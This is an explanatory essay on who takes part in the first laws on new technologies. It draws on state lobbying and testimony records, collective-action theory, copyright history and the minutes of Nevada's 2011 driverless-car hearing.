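# Who takes part in the first laws on a new technology, and how that shapes safety rules

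## What is a first-generation technology law, and what do the records show about who took part?

A first-generation technology law is the first statute that a jurisdiction writes specifically for a given technology. Before that, the people who build or use the technology are subject to general law, such as the traffic code, the law of negligence or the rules on trespass. In the United States, state legislatures have passed most of the first statutes on driverless cars, drones and artificial intelligence (AI). State legislators work fast. In California, they often pass bills after a few minutes of debate and testimony, the nonprofit news outlet CalMatters (2026) reported. When a technology is unfamiliar, legislators rely on whoever comes to explain it, so it matters who takes part.

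Some of these laws are permissive, meaning they mainly allow an activity or remove legal doubt about it. For example, Nevada's 2011 statute on autonomous vehicles, the first in the country, directed the state's motor vehicle department to write rules under which driverless cars could use public roads. Restrictive laws mainly put duties, limits or liability on those who make or use a technology. In 2013, for example, Florida barred police from gathering evidence with drones unless they had a warrant or a listed exception applied. Few statutes are purely permissive or restrictive. Nevada's also called for safety and insurance standards, and restrictive laws tend to exempt named groups or uses.

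The newest first-generation laws concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators usually set the thresholds for these laws by the amount of computation used in training and the developer's revenue. California's 2025 law, for instance, applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. A higher level of government can preempt such laws, which means barring a lower one from making its own rules on a subject. Congress can do this to the states, and a state can do it to its cities. A group that never came to a state hearing may therefore still block the state's law by persuading Congress to preempt it.

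### The life of a state bill

The evidence on participation consists mostly of position records, which are official entries showing that a group or person supported, opposed or was neutral on a bill. The number of entries for a bill and their reliability depend on the stage at which people spoke. Procedures differ by state, but California's are a useful guide because so many early AI bills started there.

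In California, a legislator with an idea for a bill sends it to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose staff draft the bill and return it for introduction, according to SACRS's *Legislative Process*, a guide from an association of county retirement systems. The idea often comes from an outside group. Californians call a group that proposes a bill and works to pass it the sponsor, and they call the legislator who carries the bill its author. During drafting, the author can talk to anyone, and other people may not know that the bill exists. These conversations leave almost no record, though staff sometimes name the sponsor later. For example, in its 2021 analysis of a lobbying disclosure bill, the California Assembly Committee on Elections (*SB 459 (Allen)*, 2021) described a 1979 law that made all lobbying reports quarterly, including those that had been monthly during the session. The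 sponsor was the state's political ethics regulator, which wanted to "simplify and reduce the burden of reporting requirements on lobbyists".

When the bill is introduced, it gets a number and becomes public. Anyone can now write a letter about it, and lobbyists who work on it must report that work. The Rules Committee then assigns it to a policy committee, where outsiders have their main chance to speak.

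Before the hearing, committee staff write an analysis that explains the bill and, in most policy committees, lists supporters and opponents, largely from the letters. The hearing is short. In a transcript that CalMatters published, Senator Thomas Umberg allows each side two main witnesses with two minutes each, so a side gets four minutes of argument however many people attend. Everyone else may give only a name, an affiliation and a position, and Umberg warns that he will cut off anyone who says more. The committee can then pass the bill, pass it with amendments, hold it or vote it down, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*.

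Each committee has its own rules for which groups its analysis lists, so the same letter can be counted by one committee and left out by another. Under the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026), a group that writes "oppose unless amended" is listed as an opponent, while one that writes "support if amended" is not listed. The California Senate Human Services Committee leaves out both. The privacy committee also sets a deadline of noon on the Monday of the week before the hearing, and staff may leave out letters that arrive later. At one hearing on a car-related bill, in another CalMatters transcript, the consumer advocate Rosemary Shahan told the chair that three allied groups were missing from the analysis because their letters had come in too late.

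The vast majority of bills also go to a fiscal committee, according to Capitol Weekly, a Sacramento news outlet. This stage can kill a bill, but it adds little to the record of who supported or opposed it. Staff of the California Senate Appropriations Committee do not list support and opposition in their analyses, and they keep position letters on file instead of forwarding them to the committee's members.

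Only legislators speak on the floor, and their votes are public. At this stage, outsiders work in offices and by telephone. The bill then goes through the same steps in the other house. California's lobbying reports cover this period, but lobbyists file them one month after each quarter ends, too late to help anyone following the bill. Senator Ben Allen, who wrote the 2021 disclosure bill, complained that the July-to-September report, which covers the last votes and the governor's decisions, reaches the public only after both are over. Clients spent more than $100 million on lobbying in that quarter in both 2019 and 2020.

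The governor can sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but they almost never do, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*. This makes the governor's office a good place to raise a late objection, where there is no public hearing, witness list or staff analysis of who called.

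Many statutes then leave the details to an agency, which publishes draft rules and takes comments. Almost anyone can submit a written comment, but these go into the agency's files and may never appear in lobbying records. Iowa's rules, as published by the Iowa Legislature (2026), appear to exempt people from registering as lobbyists if they only submit written views or ask to make an oral presentation on a proposed rule.

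### Lobbying reports and testimony

This process produces two kinds of position record. Lobbyists or their clients file lobbying reports, which cover work at any stage and often become public weeks or months later. Committee staff produce most testimony records, which list who appeared or signed in at one hearing and which side they took. Anyone can testify in most states, whereas lobbying reports cover people acting for a client or employer. The same bill can show few participants in one record and many in the other. One Colorado lobbyist told The Colorado Sun that some bills affecting individuals, rather than companies or professions, "don't have lobbyists", although members of the public come to speak on them.

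Few legislatures systematically collect and publish what organised groups did on each bill, as Butler and Miller (2022) note in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* New York asks lobbyists for bill numbers but not which side they took, according to Reinvent Albany's *New Yorkers Don't Know if Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026). California's reports also left out lobbyists' positions when Allen proposed adding them. Iowa, by contrast, requires lobbyists to declare a position on each bill they lobby for or against, a duty that Alliance for Justice (2025), which advises nonprofits on lobbying law, calls unusual.

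The largest collection of both kinds of record is CHORUS, the Dataset on Policy Choice and Organizational Representation in the United States (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024). It contains about 13 million positions on bills in 17 state legislatures between 1997 and 2022. The lobbying positions come from eight states with fairly open disclosure laws (Colorado, Iowa, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Wisconsin). The testimony comes from eleven states, two of which, Colorado and Montana, are also in the lobbying group. Massachusetts officials emailed their data. For the other states, the researchers wrote programs to copy each public website and extract names and positions from committee minutes and witness lists. They accepted the lobbying data only when they found no errors in a random check of 100 bills or documents. Testimony was far messier, and they mostly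 settled for 95% accuracy.

They also had to work out which names belonged to the same organisation, since groups often misspell or abbreviate their own names. In Massachusetts, this cut 4,371 names to about 2,670.

Arizona and Illinois supply about two thirds of the headline figure of 13 million, so it needs careful interpretation. People in Arizona can register a position online without attending a hearing or writing a letter, according to the supplement to *CHORUS*, and the average Arizona bill in the dataset has almost 400 positions. New Jersey, where the entries come from lobbying reports, averages fewer than five. One Illinois bill drew nearly 90,000 entries. States also keep records differently. Florida's Senate has only scans of handwritten appearance records, so the dataset covers only the state's House, and the South Dakota and Missouri records do not separate individuals from organisations.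 Penalties for lobbyists who break the rules also vary, from a maximum of $1,000 per violation in New Jersey to possible prison in Massachusetts. Differences in raw turnout between two states may therefore reflect their sign-in systems more than public interest in a bill.

The two kinds of record differ most in their share of neutral entries. In the dataset's published totals, about 52% of lobbying positions are neutral, compared with under 3% of testimony positions. The choice of states does not explain this gap, because it also appears within states that have both kinds of record. In Colorado, 57.5% of lobbying entries and 7.3% of testimony entries are neutral; in Montana, the figures are 32.8% and 9.3%.

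Hall and colleagues suggest that groups find it more useful to supply information or bargain over wording in private, and that a neutral entry also helps a group hide its real view. The first suggestion fits what the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* calls constructive lobbying, in which a group that dislikes a bill offers help in return for changes instead of fighting it. The way positions are recorded is probably another reason. Colorado lets clients report that they are "monitoring" or "amending" a bill, and the CHORUS coding gives anything other than support or opposition the same score as neutral, zero. A lobbyist who is only watching a bill can therefore add a neutral entry, while someone who attends a hearing just to watch adds no entry.

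The Iowa Legislature's live register, *Lobbyist Declarations*, displayed 50 entries for 23 March 2026, and 46 of them were "Undecided". One lobbyist had filed for eleven clients, including bowhunters, turkey producers and Christian schools, on the same bill in the same minute, and ten of the eleven were undecided. The Greater Des Moines Partnership appeared four times on that bill because four lobbyists had filed for it. A single afternoon proves little, but the 46 undecided entries probably don't represent 46 considered judgements or 46 separate groups.

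Ratios of support to opposition are even less reliable. The CHORUS paper describes support and opposition as fairly balanced in lobbying records, yet its summary table has nearly two opposing entries for every supporting one. For Wisconsin, the table gives 22,212 supporting entries, while the paper's network map of the state has 34,179, even though the map leaves out the least active groups. The table's support and opposition columns may have been swapped. That mistake wouldn't affect the neutral shares, but any claim from the table about how often lobbyists oppose bills should wait until someone has checked it against the underlying data.

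The data on 17 states also do not cover California, Nevada or New York, and they stop at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Researchers studying the first driverless-car law and the main frontier AI bills therefore have to work from hearing minutes, staff analyses and letters. California's letters are public records, but CalMatters reported in March 2026 that only legislators and their employees can use the portal that holds them. Outsiders must request the letters bill by bill, and the legislature handles more than 2,000 bills a year. When CalMatters asked the Assembly for all letters from 1 January to 10 February, it got them in May. By then, two bills to put the letters online had stalled without a hearing.

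### What an empty opposition column can mean

Even a complete set of letters would not show what happened while a bill was being drafted. For example, a carmaker's lawyers might help write a bill, and a trade association might get the exemption it wants before the bill is introduced. Both might then appear in the file as supporters, or not at all, and the file would not show what the bill looked like before they got involved.

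The records can also hide deals struck between hearings. The California privacy committee wants letters submitted to it directly, and its staff may leave out groups that wrote only to other committees, so as not to list any that have "moved to neutral or changed positions due to amendments". This is sensible for legislators, who need to know where groups stand today, but it means that a bill with a dozen early opponents can reach its last committee with none listed. The committee also assumes that a group's last letter still holds, so an organisation that has quietly dropped its opposition stays on the list until it writes again. Researchers can recover some of this history by comparing the analyses from each stage, alongside the amendments made in between.

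Silence from a group that never wrote is harder to interpret. Its members may have read the bill and found it acceptable, thought it would not affect them, never heard of it, or objected but had nobody free to send to the capitol. If they read the bill and accepted it, their silence is some evidence that it is tolerable to the people it affects, but if they never heard of it, their silence is not evidence of that. The group's later conduct can help distinguish these explanations. If it fights the same language in another state a year later, it probably did not accept the first bill or think itself unaffected, but it may have either not known about that bill or lacked the means to oppose it.

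## Why do people affected by a new technology often stay away?

A group can stay silent on a bill that all its members know about and dislike. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that in a large group, each member's self-interest usually stops the group from organising to advance a shared interest. Many political scientists at the time assumed that people with a shared interest would organise.

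### Olson's argument

Olson assumes that people weigh the effort and expense of an action against what they get from it. His second premise is that lobbying produces what he calls collective goods, which a group cannot feasibly withhold from any of its members. If an industry wins a tariff, for example, every firm in it can charge the higher price, including firms that gave nothing to the campaign. Similarly, the defeat of a harmful bill protects the people who stayed at home as well as those who testified.

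Someone who pays for a collective good alone bears the whole cost but gets only part of the gain. According to Olson, a group member therefore has reason to act alone only if their share of the group's gain is greater than the whole cost. A firm with half an industry's sales may meet this condition, but one consumer among a million almost never will.

Group size also affects how members respond to each other. If three firms share a lobbyist and one stops paying, the other two will notice and may stop as well, so each has a reason to keep paying. In a group of a million, nobody notices one missing contribution. Large groups also cost more to organise, because someone has to find the members, hire staff and get everyone to agree on how to split the bill before the group has achieved anything.

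Olson concludes that a large group will not act in its common interest, even if its members agree on the goal, unless someone coerces them or offers them a "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on whether each person contributes. Olson points out that no major modern state has supported itself on voluntary contributions, even with the help of patriotism. In his account, large lobbies attract members by other means, such as compulsory union membership or the insurance that a farm organisation sells, and use the proceeds to pay for their lobbying.

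Olson calls a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to justify providing it alone. He calls a large group latent if no single member's contribution makes a noticeable difference. Intermediate groups fall between these two. They are small enough for members to watch each other, but they may or may not cooperate. Olson's examples of large groups without a lobby include taxpayers, consumers and migrant farm workers.

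Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, but people do join causes. The political scientist James Q. Wilson replied that they also join for company, status or the satisfaction of serving a goal they believe in, as Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* explains. Olson accepted that the theory fits economic groups better than religious or philanthropic ones. It is therefore safer to predict from the theory that few members of a large group will take part than that none will.

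### A worked example

Suppose a bill would let a company test a new machine on public streets. The company would gain $10 million. A million residents would each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury costing $200,000, which is an expected loss of $20. The bill would therefore cost residents $20 million in total, twice what the company would gain. But taking part in the hearing costs each participant $500 in travel, preparation and lost wages, far more than a resident's expected loss.

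The company will attend, because its testimony only has to raise the bill's chance of passing by 0.005 percentage points to be worth the $500. A resident would stay home even if their testimony were certain to defeat the bill, because attending would cost them $500 and save them only $20. The committee would then hear from one supporter and no opponents of a bill that does more harm than good.

Residents could share the cost of sending a witness. If the witness were certain to defeat the bill, 26 residents could pay about $19 each and all gain slightly. If the witness raised the chance of defeat by only one percentage point, the trip would be worth only 20 cents to each resident, and more than 2,500 would have to contribute to make it worthwhile. Someone would have to recruit them, and each would be better off if the others paid.

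The table below shows hypothetical cases in which each participant can shift the bill's chances by one percentage point. The cases differ in how likely the harm is, when it happens and who expects it.

| Case | Number affected | Stake of each | Value of shifting the odds by one point | Worth $500? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Company | 1 | $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| Residents, original risk | 1,000,000 | $20 | $0.20 | No |
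| Residents, injury 50 times likelier | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $10 | No |
| Residents, original risk but ten years away, discounted at 5% a year | 1,000,000 | $12.28 | $0.12 | No |
| Same total harm, falling on 100 people who know it will be them | 100 | $200,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

Even when the injury is 50 times more likely and the expected harm reaches $1 billion, no resident has a financial reason to attend. Delaying the harm makes little difference to people who already weren't going to attend. It matters more to an organisation choosing between bills, because the organisation must weigh a harm ten years away against harms its members already feel.

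Knowing who will suffer makes the biggest difference. The original risk and the last row both come to $20 million, but in the last row 100 people know that they will bear it. Nobody can identify those people before the machines arrive. After the injuries, they know who they are, and a later bill on compensation could be worth up to $200,000 to each of them. They may therefore be determined to testify on that bill, even if none of them testified at the first hearing.

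People are also more likely to take part when it requires little time or money. Olson notes that people who would not give money to a cause will still vote for it or sign a petition, because they ignore the time and money involved when the amount is small enough. This may be one reason Arizona's online system collects so many positions. A legislature could lower the $500 in the example by taking remote testimony, although this would not help residents who had never heard of the bill.

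The company in the example is a concentrated interest, one of a few people or firms that a law affects heavily. The residents are a diffuse interest, a large group in which the effect on each person is small or uncertain. If the bill instead banned the machine, the company would lose $10 million and each resident would be $20 better off. The company would still attend, now to oppose the bill, and the residents would still be missing. The theory therefore predicts that opponents will be missing from debates over many permissive laws, and supporters from debates over many restrictive ones.

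### Four patterns of attendance

Wilson turned this contrast into a general typology, which sorts policies by whether the costs and the benefits each fall on a few people or on many. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of a book that Wilson edited, lists the names of the four types. The typology is based on how people perceive the costs and benefits, so a mistaken belief about who will bear the costs can change who takes part. Wilson was explaining political conflict in general, and the table applies his idea to hearings.

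| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: organised supporters and organised opponents attend | Entrepreneurial politics: the people who would pay attend, and someone else has to speak for those who would benefit |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics: the people who would benefit attend, with few or no opponents | Majoritarian politics: few groups have a strong reason to attend on either side |

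A permissive law that helps one company and puts a small risk on everyone else is typical of client politics. Google's promotion of Nevada's driverless-car bill in 2011 looks like an example. Restrictive laws can also fit this pattern. Established firms may ask for licences or safety standards that keep out competitors, while consumers, who pay slightly higher prices, stay away. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) reports that Wilson expected the beneficiaries in such cases to keep the subject quiet, so that the people who bear the risk or the higher prices would not be provoked to organise.

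Entrepreneurial politics covers most laws that restrict a particular industry to protect the public. The industry can be expected to turn up and object. Support depends on an ambitious legislator, a campaigner or an advocacy group, and Gustavsson reports that they tend to focus on an "evil", preferably with an identifiable company or victim. A permissive law can also fit this type if it lets everyone do something that a few firms now profit from preventing. For example, manufacturers would turn up to oppose a bill letting owners repair their own machines.

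In interest-group politics, both sides should take part whether the law is permissive or restrictive. A union might oppose a permissive bill that threatens its members' jobs, and one industry might ask for restrictions on another. In majoritarian politics, few groups should take part in debates over either kind of law. If a bill gives everyone a small convenience at a small risk, or puts a small duty on everyone for a small gain in safety, few groups have much to win or lose, so voters' general views about government matter more than lobbying.

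The Stanford teaching note *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* lists river and harbour projects under client politics, closing loopholes under entrepreneurial politics, telecommunications under interest-group politics and increases in welfare under majoritarian politics. A new technology is harder to classify. DeLong mentions an objection by the law professor Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when, as is common, nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. Legislators writing a first law are often in this position. The company asking for permission can estimate its own gain, but the people who may lose out cannot estimate their loss. The bill can therefore look like client politics or majoritarian politics at the hearing and turn into interest-group politics later.

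Wilson also distinguished adopting a new policy from changing an existing one. In Gustavsson's account, Wilson thought organised groups could rarely bring about a major new policy on their own, because a crisis, strong leadership or a shift in opinion must first make the subject a matter for government. The federal car-safety laws of the 1960s, for example, passed despite the objections of well-organised businesses. Wilson's argument is a useful check on Olson's, but it applies best to laws that greatly extend what government does. A short bill confirming that a company may test a machine may need only a legislator willing to sponsor it.

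### Why most bills stay quiet

Olson and Wilson explain attendance mainly by what each group stands to gain or lose. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider added that the people already in a dispute try to control who joins it. He compared politics to a fight with a crowd watching. The winning side wants the crowd to stay out, and the losing side has a reason to draw it in. Attendance therefore depends partly on whether anyone at the hearing is losing and wants help. If a bill has no opponents at the start, nobody has a reason to recruit any.

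Lobbying of Congress is concentrated on a small share of issues. Baumgartner and Leech (2001), in *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, used about 19,000 federal lobbying reports from the second half of 1996 to study a random sample of 137 issues. The median issue attracted 15 interest groups. The 5% of issues with the most lobbying accounted for more than 45% of the total, while the half with the least accounted for less than 3%. One set of spending bills drew 1,788 organisations. Twenty-three issues drew only one, and 16 of those were broader than a favour for a single client, including the handling of caesium waste and refuges for wildlife.

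Public-interest groups were almost entirely missing from the issues with the fewest participants. Nonprofits and citizen groups accounted for only one of the 41 entries on the 32 issues with one or two participants. They accounted for 20 entries on the 31 issues with three to ten participants, fewer than one per issue, and an average of 22 per issue on the 37 busiest. Businesses and trade associations made up between 54% and 61% of participants at every level, so the main difference on the issues with few participants was that hardly anyone was there to argue against them.

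Baumgartner and Leech gave busier issues a greater chance of entering the sample, so quiet issues were probably even more common in Congress than the figures suggest. But some small citizen groups were active without appearing in the data, because organisations that spent less than $20,500 on lobbying in six months did not have to register, and the lobbying reports leave out testimony at hearings and grassroots campaigns. Hug and Jourdain's *Explaining Policy Bandwagons with Markov Models* describes a study of 1,691 Scottish government consultations between 1982 and 2007 that also found a few crowded issues among many quiet ones.

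The importance of an issue only partly explains how many groups lobby on it. Baumgartner and Leech cite another study's figures for Senate votes on Supreme Court nominees, where the number of active groups ranged from 39 for Anthony Kennedy to 145 for Robert Bork, even though the job was the same. They suggest that lobbyists watch each other and join when an issue seems likely to advance. Two bills of similar importance can then attract very different numbers of groups because one drew attention early. A first bill on an unfamiliar technology often lacks that early attention.

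Busy organisations also have to skip some issues. One union lobbyist told the researchers that half of the union's lobbying staff had spent more than a year on a single China trade bill, although hundreds of other issues concerned its members. Businesses can cover more issues. In the same data, trade associations and businesses with their own lobbyists together reported spending more than nine times as much as nonprofits and citizen groups. This gap is one measure of the imbalance critics describe when they say the interest-group system's chorus sings "with an upper class accent", a phrase quoted in a politics textbook from eCampusOntario.

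### People who do not yet know they are affected

In Olson's theory, the residents know about the bill and have decided that it isn't worth their time. With a new technology, many people never make that decision. A taxi driver may not realize that a bill about testing vehicles could affect taxi work ten years later. Some people who will be hurt have not yet moved to the state, and some companies that will depend on the technology do not yet exist. Making the hearing easier to attend will not bring these people to it.

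Organisations may also form only after government has begun to act. Leech et al. (2004) argue that groups and government programmes grow together, and that because collective action is difficult, the number of groups probably depends on government growth. A new agency, licence or subsidy gives people something specific to defend or attack, and a list of others in the same position. If this is right, a first law can help create the groups that were missing when legislators wrote it.

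American copyright law shows what can happen when legislators leave the details to the groups that already exist. The law professor Jessica Litman has traced this practice through the twentieth century. *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change* (Litman, 1989) opens with one congressman asking another to agree that the subject is too technical for an ordinary member. Congress solved this problem by asking the affected industries to negotiate with each other and enacting much of what they agreed. Litman argues that each industry in these negotiations looked after itself, usually by winning a narrow exemption suited to its existing business. Industries that arose later faced broad prohibitions and had no exemption that fitted them.

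Two kinds of affected group were missing from the early drafting of the 1909 Copyright Act. The makers of piano rolls and phonographs were already in business but had no part in the early drafting conferences. They had the means to fight the resulting bill in Congress, so the final Act let them record a song for a fixed fee of two cents a copy once its owner had allowed anyone else to record it. Film companies were newer and less organised, and the Act was written without them and did not mention motion pictures. In 1911, the Supreme Court held a film company liable for making *Ben-Hur* without permission, and Congress added films to the law the following year.

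The next complete revision took effect in 1978, but book publishers, music publishers, songwriters and authors had settled its rules on commissioned work and on taking back transferred rights in April 1965, according to notes by Tushnet (2026) in *29th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Spring Symposium*. They based their bargain on how courts then treated freelance work, and the law later changed in a way they had not expected. Litman (1987), in *Copyright Compromise and Legislative History*, studied how such private bargains became the text of the statute. Once there, they are hard to reopen because a change for one group threatens what another received in exchange.

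Congress gave computers and other new uses to a separate commission because it could not yet judge them. The commission reported in July 1978, and the president signed an amendment based on its work in December 1980, according to Digital Law Online's *Copyright Law and Practice*. A committee was already considering cable television again in June 1977, six months before most of the new copyright Act took effect. Copyright is an imperfect guide to safety law because the missing parties were often businesses that soon had money and lawyers, whereas future accident victims may never become as well organised as the film industry did.

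### How absent people can still be represented

Voters with clear preferences can influence policy without organising or attending a hearing. Olson conceded in an appendix added in 1971 that consumers or farm workers might get helpful laws without a lobby because politicians want their votes. *Legislators and Interest Groups* (1986), by Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger, models this process. In the model, interest groups offer legislators resources, such as campaign money, in return for work on a policy. A legislator whose voters dislike the policy would lose votes by helping, and so asks for more in return. The group therefore looks for a legislator whose voters don't mind.

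This is a strong reply to the claim that unorganised people have no power, but it depends on voters having an opinion, and few do when a technology is new. A company looking for a legislator whose voters are indifferent can then choose from almost the whole legislature. Voters' protection should grow as they learn about the technology, so it will often be weakest for the first law.

Gunnar Trumbull goes further in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), arguing that diffuse interests can have an advantage because they are diffuse. A policy needs to look legitimate, and an industry that asks for something alone looks selfish. Companies and officials therefore seek allies who can plausibly speak for the public, and those allies gain influence over the result. The public's absence is less worrying if the people who do take part need public approval. At a first hearing, however, a company can claim to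 serve the public interest without such allies. It may say, perhaps correctly, that its machine will save lives, and nobody else in the room may know enough to test the claim.

Sometimes a second industry opposes the first. Wansley (2015) argues that when powerful private groups oppose a rule in the public interest, the best strategy is sometimes "to fight fire with fire". For example, Baumgartner and Leech describe how carmakers joined environmental groups in 1999 to support stricter limits on sulphur in petrol, because cleaner fuel shifted some of the burden of reducing pollution from them to oil companies. Such help lasts only as long as the interests overlap. An insurer might press for safety testing that reduces its claims, but would have no business reason to press for rules on harms it doesn't insure.

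Individuals can also take on the work. Political scientists call them *policy entrepreneurs* when they invest their own time and reputation in promoting a policy. They may want votes, a career, public recognition or simply the policy itself. In Olson's terms, they are willing to pay the $500 because they get something from the campaign that the other residents do not. Donors can cover some of the cost, as philanthropists have for several AI safety groups. Olson warned in the 1971 appendix that an entrepreneur cannot fund a large movement from voluntary contributions alone and needs some selective incentive to keep it going. Entrepreneurs also choose which harms to work on, and it is easier to campaign against dramatic harms with sympathetic victims than against small risks to a million people.

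A government can instead pay someone to attend. Many American states have a public consumer advocate, an office that represents household customers when an electricity or gas company asks regulators to approve its prices. Each household has only a few dollars at stake in a typical case, while the company may have millions, as in the worked example. The state solves this problem as Olson's theory suggests, by making everyone contribute through taxes or utility bills. In 1975, Congress also allowed the Federal Trade Commission to pay the costs of groups whose interests "would not otherwise be represented" in its rulemaking, as the magazine Regulation (1979) reported.

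Consumer advocates appear to affect regulators' decisions. *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller, 2014) found that, in electricity price cases, regulators allowed companies lower returns on shareholders' investment in states with an advocate. Part of the difference may have other causes, since politicians who create an advocate's office may also favour lower prices in other ways. A lower return may also not benefit customers if it discourages investment they need.

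Utility cases are also easier to staff with advocates than hearings on a new technology. A price case has known customers, a specific request and a regulator that must consider evidence before it decides. An advocate for the people affected by a new machine would have to work out who they are and what might happen to them before the committee's deadline for letters.

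## Who took part in the first driverless-car laws?

On 7 April 2011, the transportation committee of the Nevada Assembly, the state's lower house, heard two bills in a row on new ways of getting people around. Taxi companies opposed the first, AB 509, which would have made it easier for a nonprofit to sell rides to elderly people. The second, AB 511, contained what became the country's first driverless-car law and drew no opposition. The lobbyist David Goldwater spoke on both bills, opposing AB 509 for two cab companies and then presenting the driverless-car half of AB 511 for Google.

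### Two bills in one afternoon

Nevada requires most businesses that carry paying passengers to hold a state certificate. To get one, they must show that their finances are sound and pass background checks. In 2009, legislators ended an exemption for nonprofits that charge for rides. AB 509 would have restored it for groups such as ITN Las Vegas Valley, which used paid and volunteer drivers to transport older and visually impaired members. ITN's director, Fran Smith, was the only person to speak in favor of the bill, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011). Smith said that ITN already inspected its cars and checked its drivers' records, but that officials had struggled to work out which certificate fitted its unusual model.

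Marc Gordon, general counsel of Yellow Checker Star, which ran 567 cabs and employed 1,600 drivers, led the opposition. He praised ITN but argued that less honourable operators would use the exemption to run unlicensed and unsafe cars. Assemblywoman Dina Neal asked whether he was really worried about competition, and he replied that he had never mentioned it. Goldwater, speaking for Desert Cab and Nellis Cab, endorsed Gordon's remarks and added that his clients had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on equipment for disabled passengers. He said he would certainly be leery of putting his parents in an unregulated vehicle. A wheelchair-van company also objected. An advocate for older people took no side, and neither did Andrew MacKay, who chaired the state authority that would have lost its power to license ITN, though MacKay agreed with Gordon that the exemption might open a Pandora's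 box.

The committee then turned to AB 511, which combined two unrelated requests. A lobbyist for General Motors presented the first, on parking privileges for electric cars. Goldwater, who had spoken for two taxi companies a short time earlier, presented the second. He described what amounted to a driverless taxi, asking members to imagine calling a car by phone, riding to work in it, and releasing it to pick up someone else.

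Google made what sounded like a small request: that the state's motor vehicle department write rules for driverless cars and create a licence endorsement for people who operated them. Goldwater said the department would deal with safety as it did for every other class of licence, and that Google wanted no grants or special tax breaks. In return, the state might attract engineers and factories by having a law ready before the technology. Troy Dillard, an official from the department, had already agreed an amendment with him. The original bill called for a new class of driver's licence, and Dillard said the department could add an endorsement to existing licences without extra money.

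Members asked whether Google would commit to developing the cars in Nevada, who should set the insurance rules, and when the cars would arrive. Google would not commit, and Goldwater gave no date. One assemblyman wondered about sending his children alone in one to their grandmother's house, and Goldwater replied that this would one day be safer than having their father drive them. Nobody asked for evidence of this or raised the effect on people who drive for a living.

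The only outside supporter, a lobbyist for the City of Reno, talked about the city's plans to go green and its solar-powered parking kiosks. In response, a member asked the only question about a cost to ordinary residents, wanting to be sure that parking-meter rates wouldn't rise to pay for the electric cars. The chair then asked for opponents and neutral witnesses, and no one came forward.

AB 509 died nine days later under a deadline rule, without a committee vote (Nevada Legislature, *AB509*, 2011). The cab companies probably helped to stop it, but the committee had also heard a warning from the state's own regulator, and the chair gave no public reason for not holding a vote. AB 511 passed the Assembly 36 to 6 and the Senate 20 to 1, and the governor signed it on 16 June (Nevada Legislature, *AB511*, 2011).

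### Why the cab companies fought only one of them

AB 511 only partly fits Wilson's model of client politics, in which a few beneficiaries attend and the many people who bear the risk do not. The model describes pedestrians and other motorists fairly well, but not the cab companies, which were few in number and had sent their lawyers and lobbyists to the same hearing. Those representatives could have stayed for the next bill with almost no extra effort.

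Timing is a likely reason. ITN was a new service in Las Vegas that wanted to charge fares straight away, whereas Goldwater could not say when anyone would ride in a driverless cab. A company that discounts distant losses, as in the worked example in the previous section, would reasonably worry more about ITN's handful of volunteer drivers than about driverless cabs.

The owners may also have expected to benefit, since a driverless cab has no driver to pay and nothing in AB 511 stopped a cab company from buying one. Yellow Checker Star's 1,600 drivers and drivers at other firms had the most to lose. Their employers' witnesses had no reason to speak for them on this point, and no union appears on the list of those present. Counting "the taxi industry" as represented that afternoon would therefore overlook the difference between the owners' interests and the drivers'.

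A third possibility is that Goldwater, who lobbied for both the bill's promoter and two of the cab companies, may have kept AB 511 from those two companies. Companies often rely on lobbyists to tell them about bills that might hurt them. But the minutes contain no evidence that he did this. Yellow Checker Star had its own representatives anyway, and one of its executives had attended an earlier hearing at which Goldwater explained the technology.

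### The texting bill

At that hearing, on 22 February 2011, the Senate's transportation committee considered SB 140, a bill to ban texting and the use of handheld phones while driving. Goldwater supported it and asked for an exemption for robotic cars. He told the senators that Google's seven test cars had driven 1,000 miles without human intervention and more than 140,000 miles with occasional human control, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2011). He said their only accident had happened when another vehicle hit one from behind at a traffic light. By these figures, the cars had driven less than 1% of their miles without human intervention, but no senator asked how often the drivers had taken over, or why.

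Senator John Lee saw what the technology could mean for work. He asked whether it was heading towards moving goods "without human intervention", and Goldwater said that it was. Paul Enos, the head of the state's trucking association, testified a few minutes later and asked the committee to exempt citizens band radios, which truckers use to talk to dispatchers and warn each other of hazards. Bill Shranko, the chief operations officer of Yellow Checker Star, was neutral on the bill but feared that it would put every cab in the state out of business, because Nevada law required cabs to carry a radio with a handheld microphone. A volunteer who coordinated amateur radio operators also wanted an exemption. None of the three commented on Google's cars.

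Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain why the truckers and Yellow Checker Star stayed silent in April. Both industries had people at a hearing where Google's lobbyist described driverless vehicles and said he would seek a law for them. They spent their few minutes talking about the radios their drivers already used.

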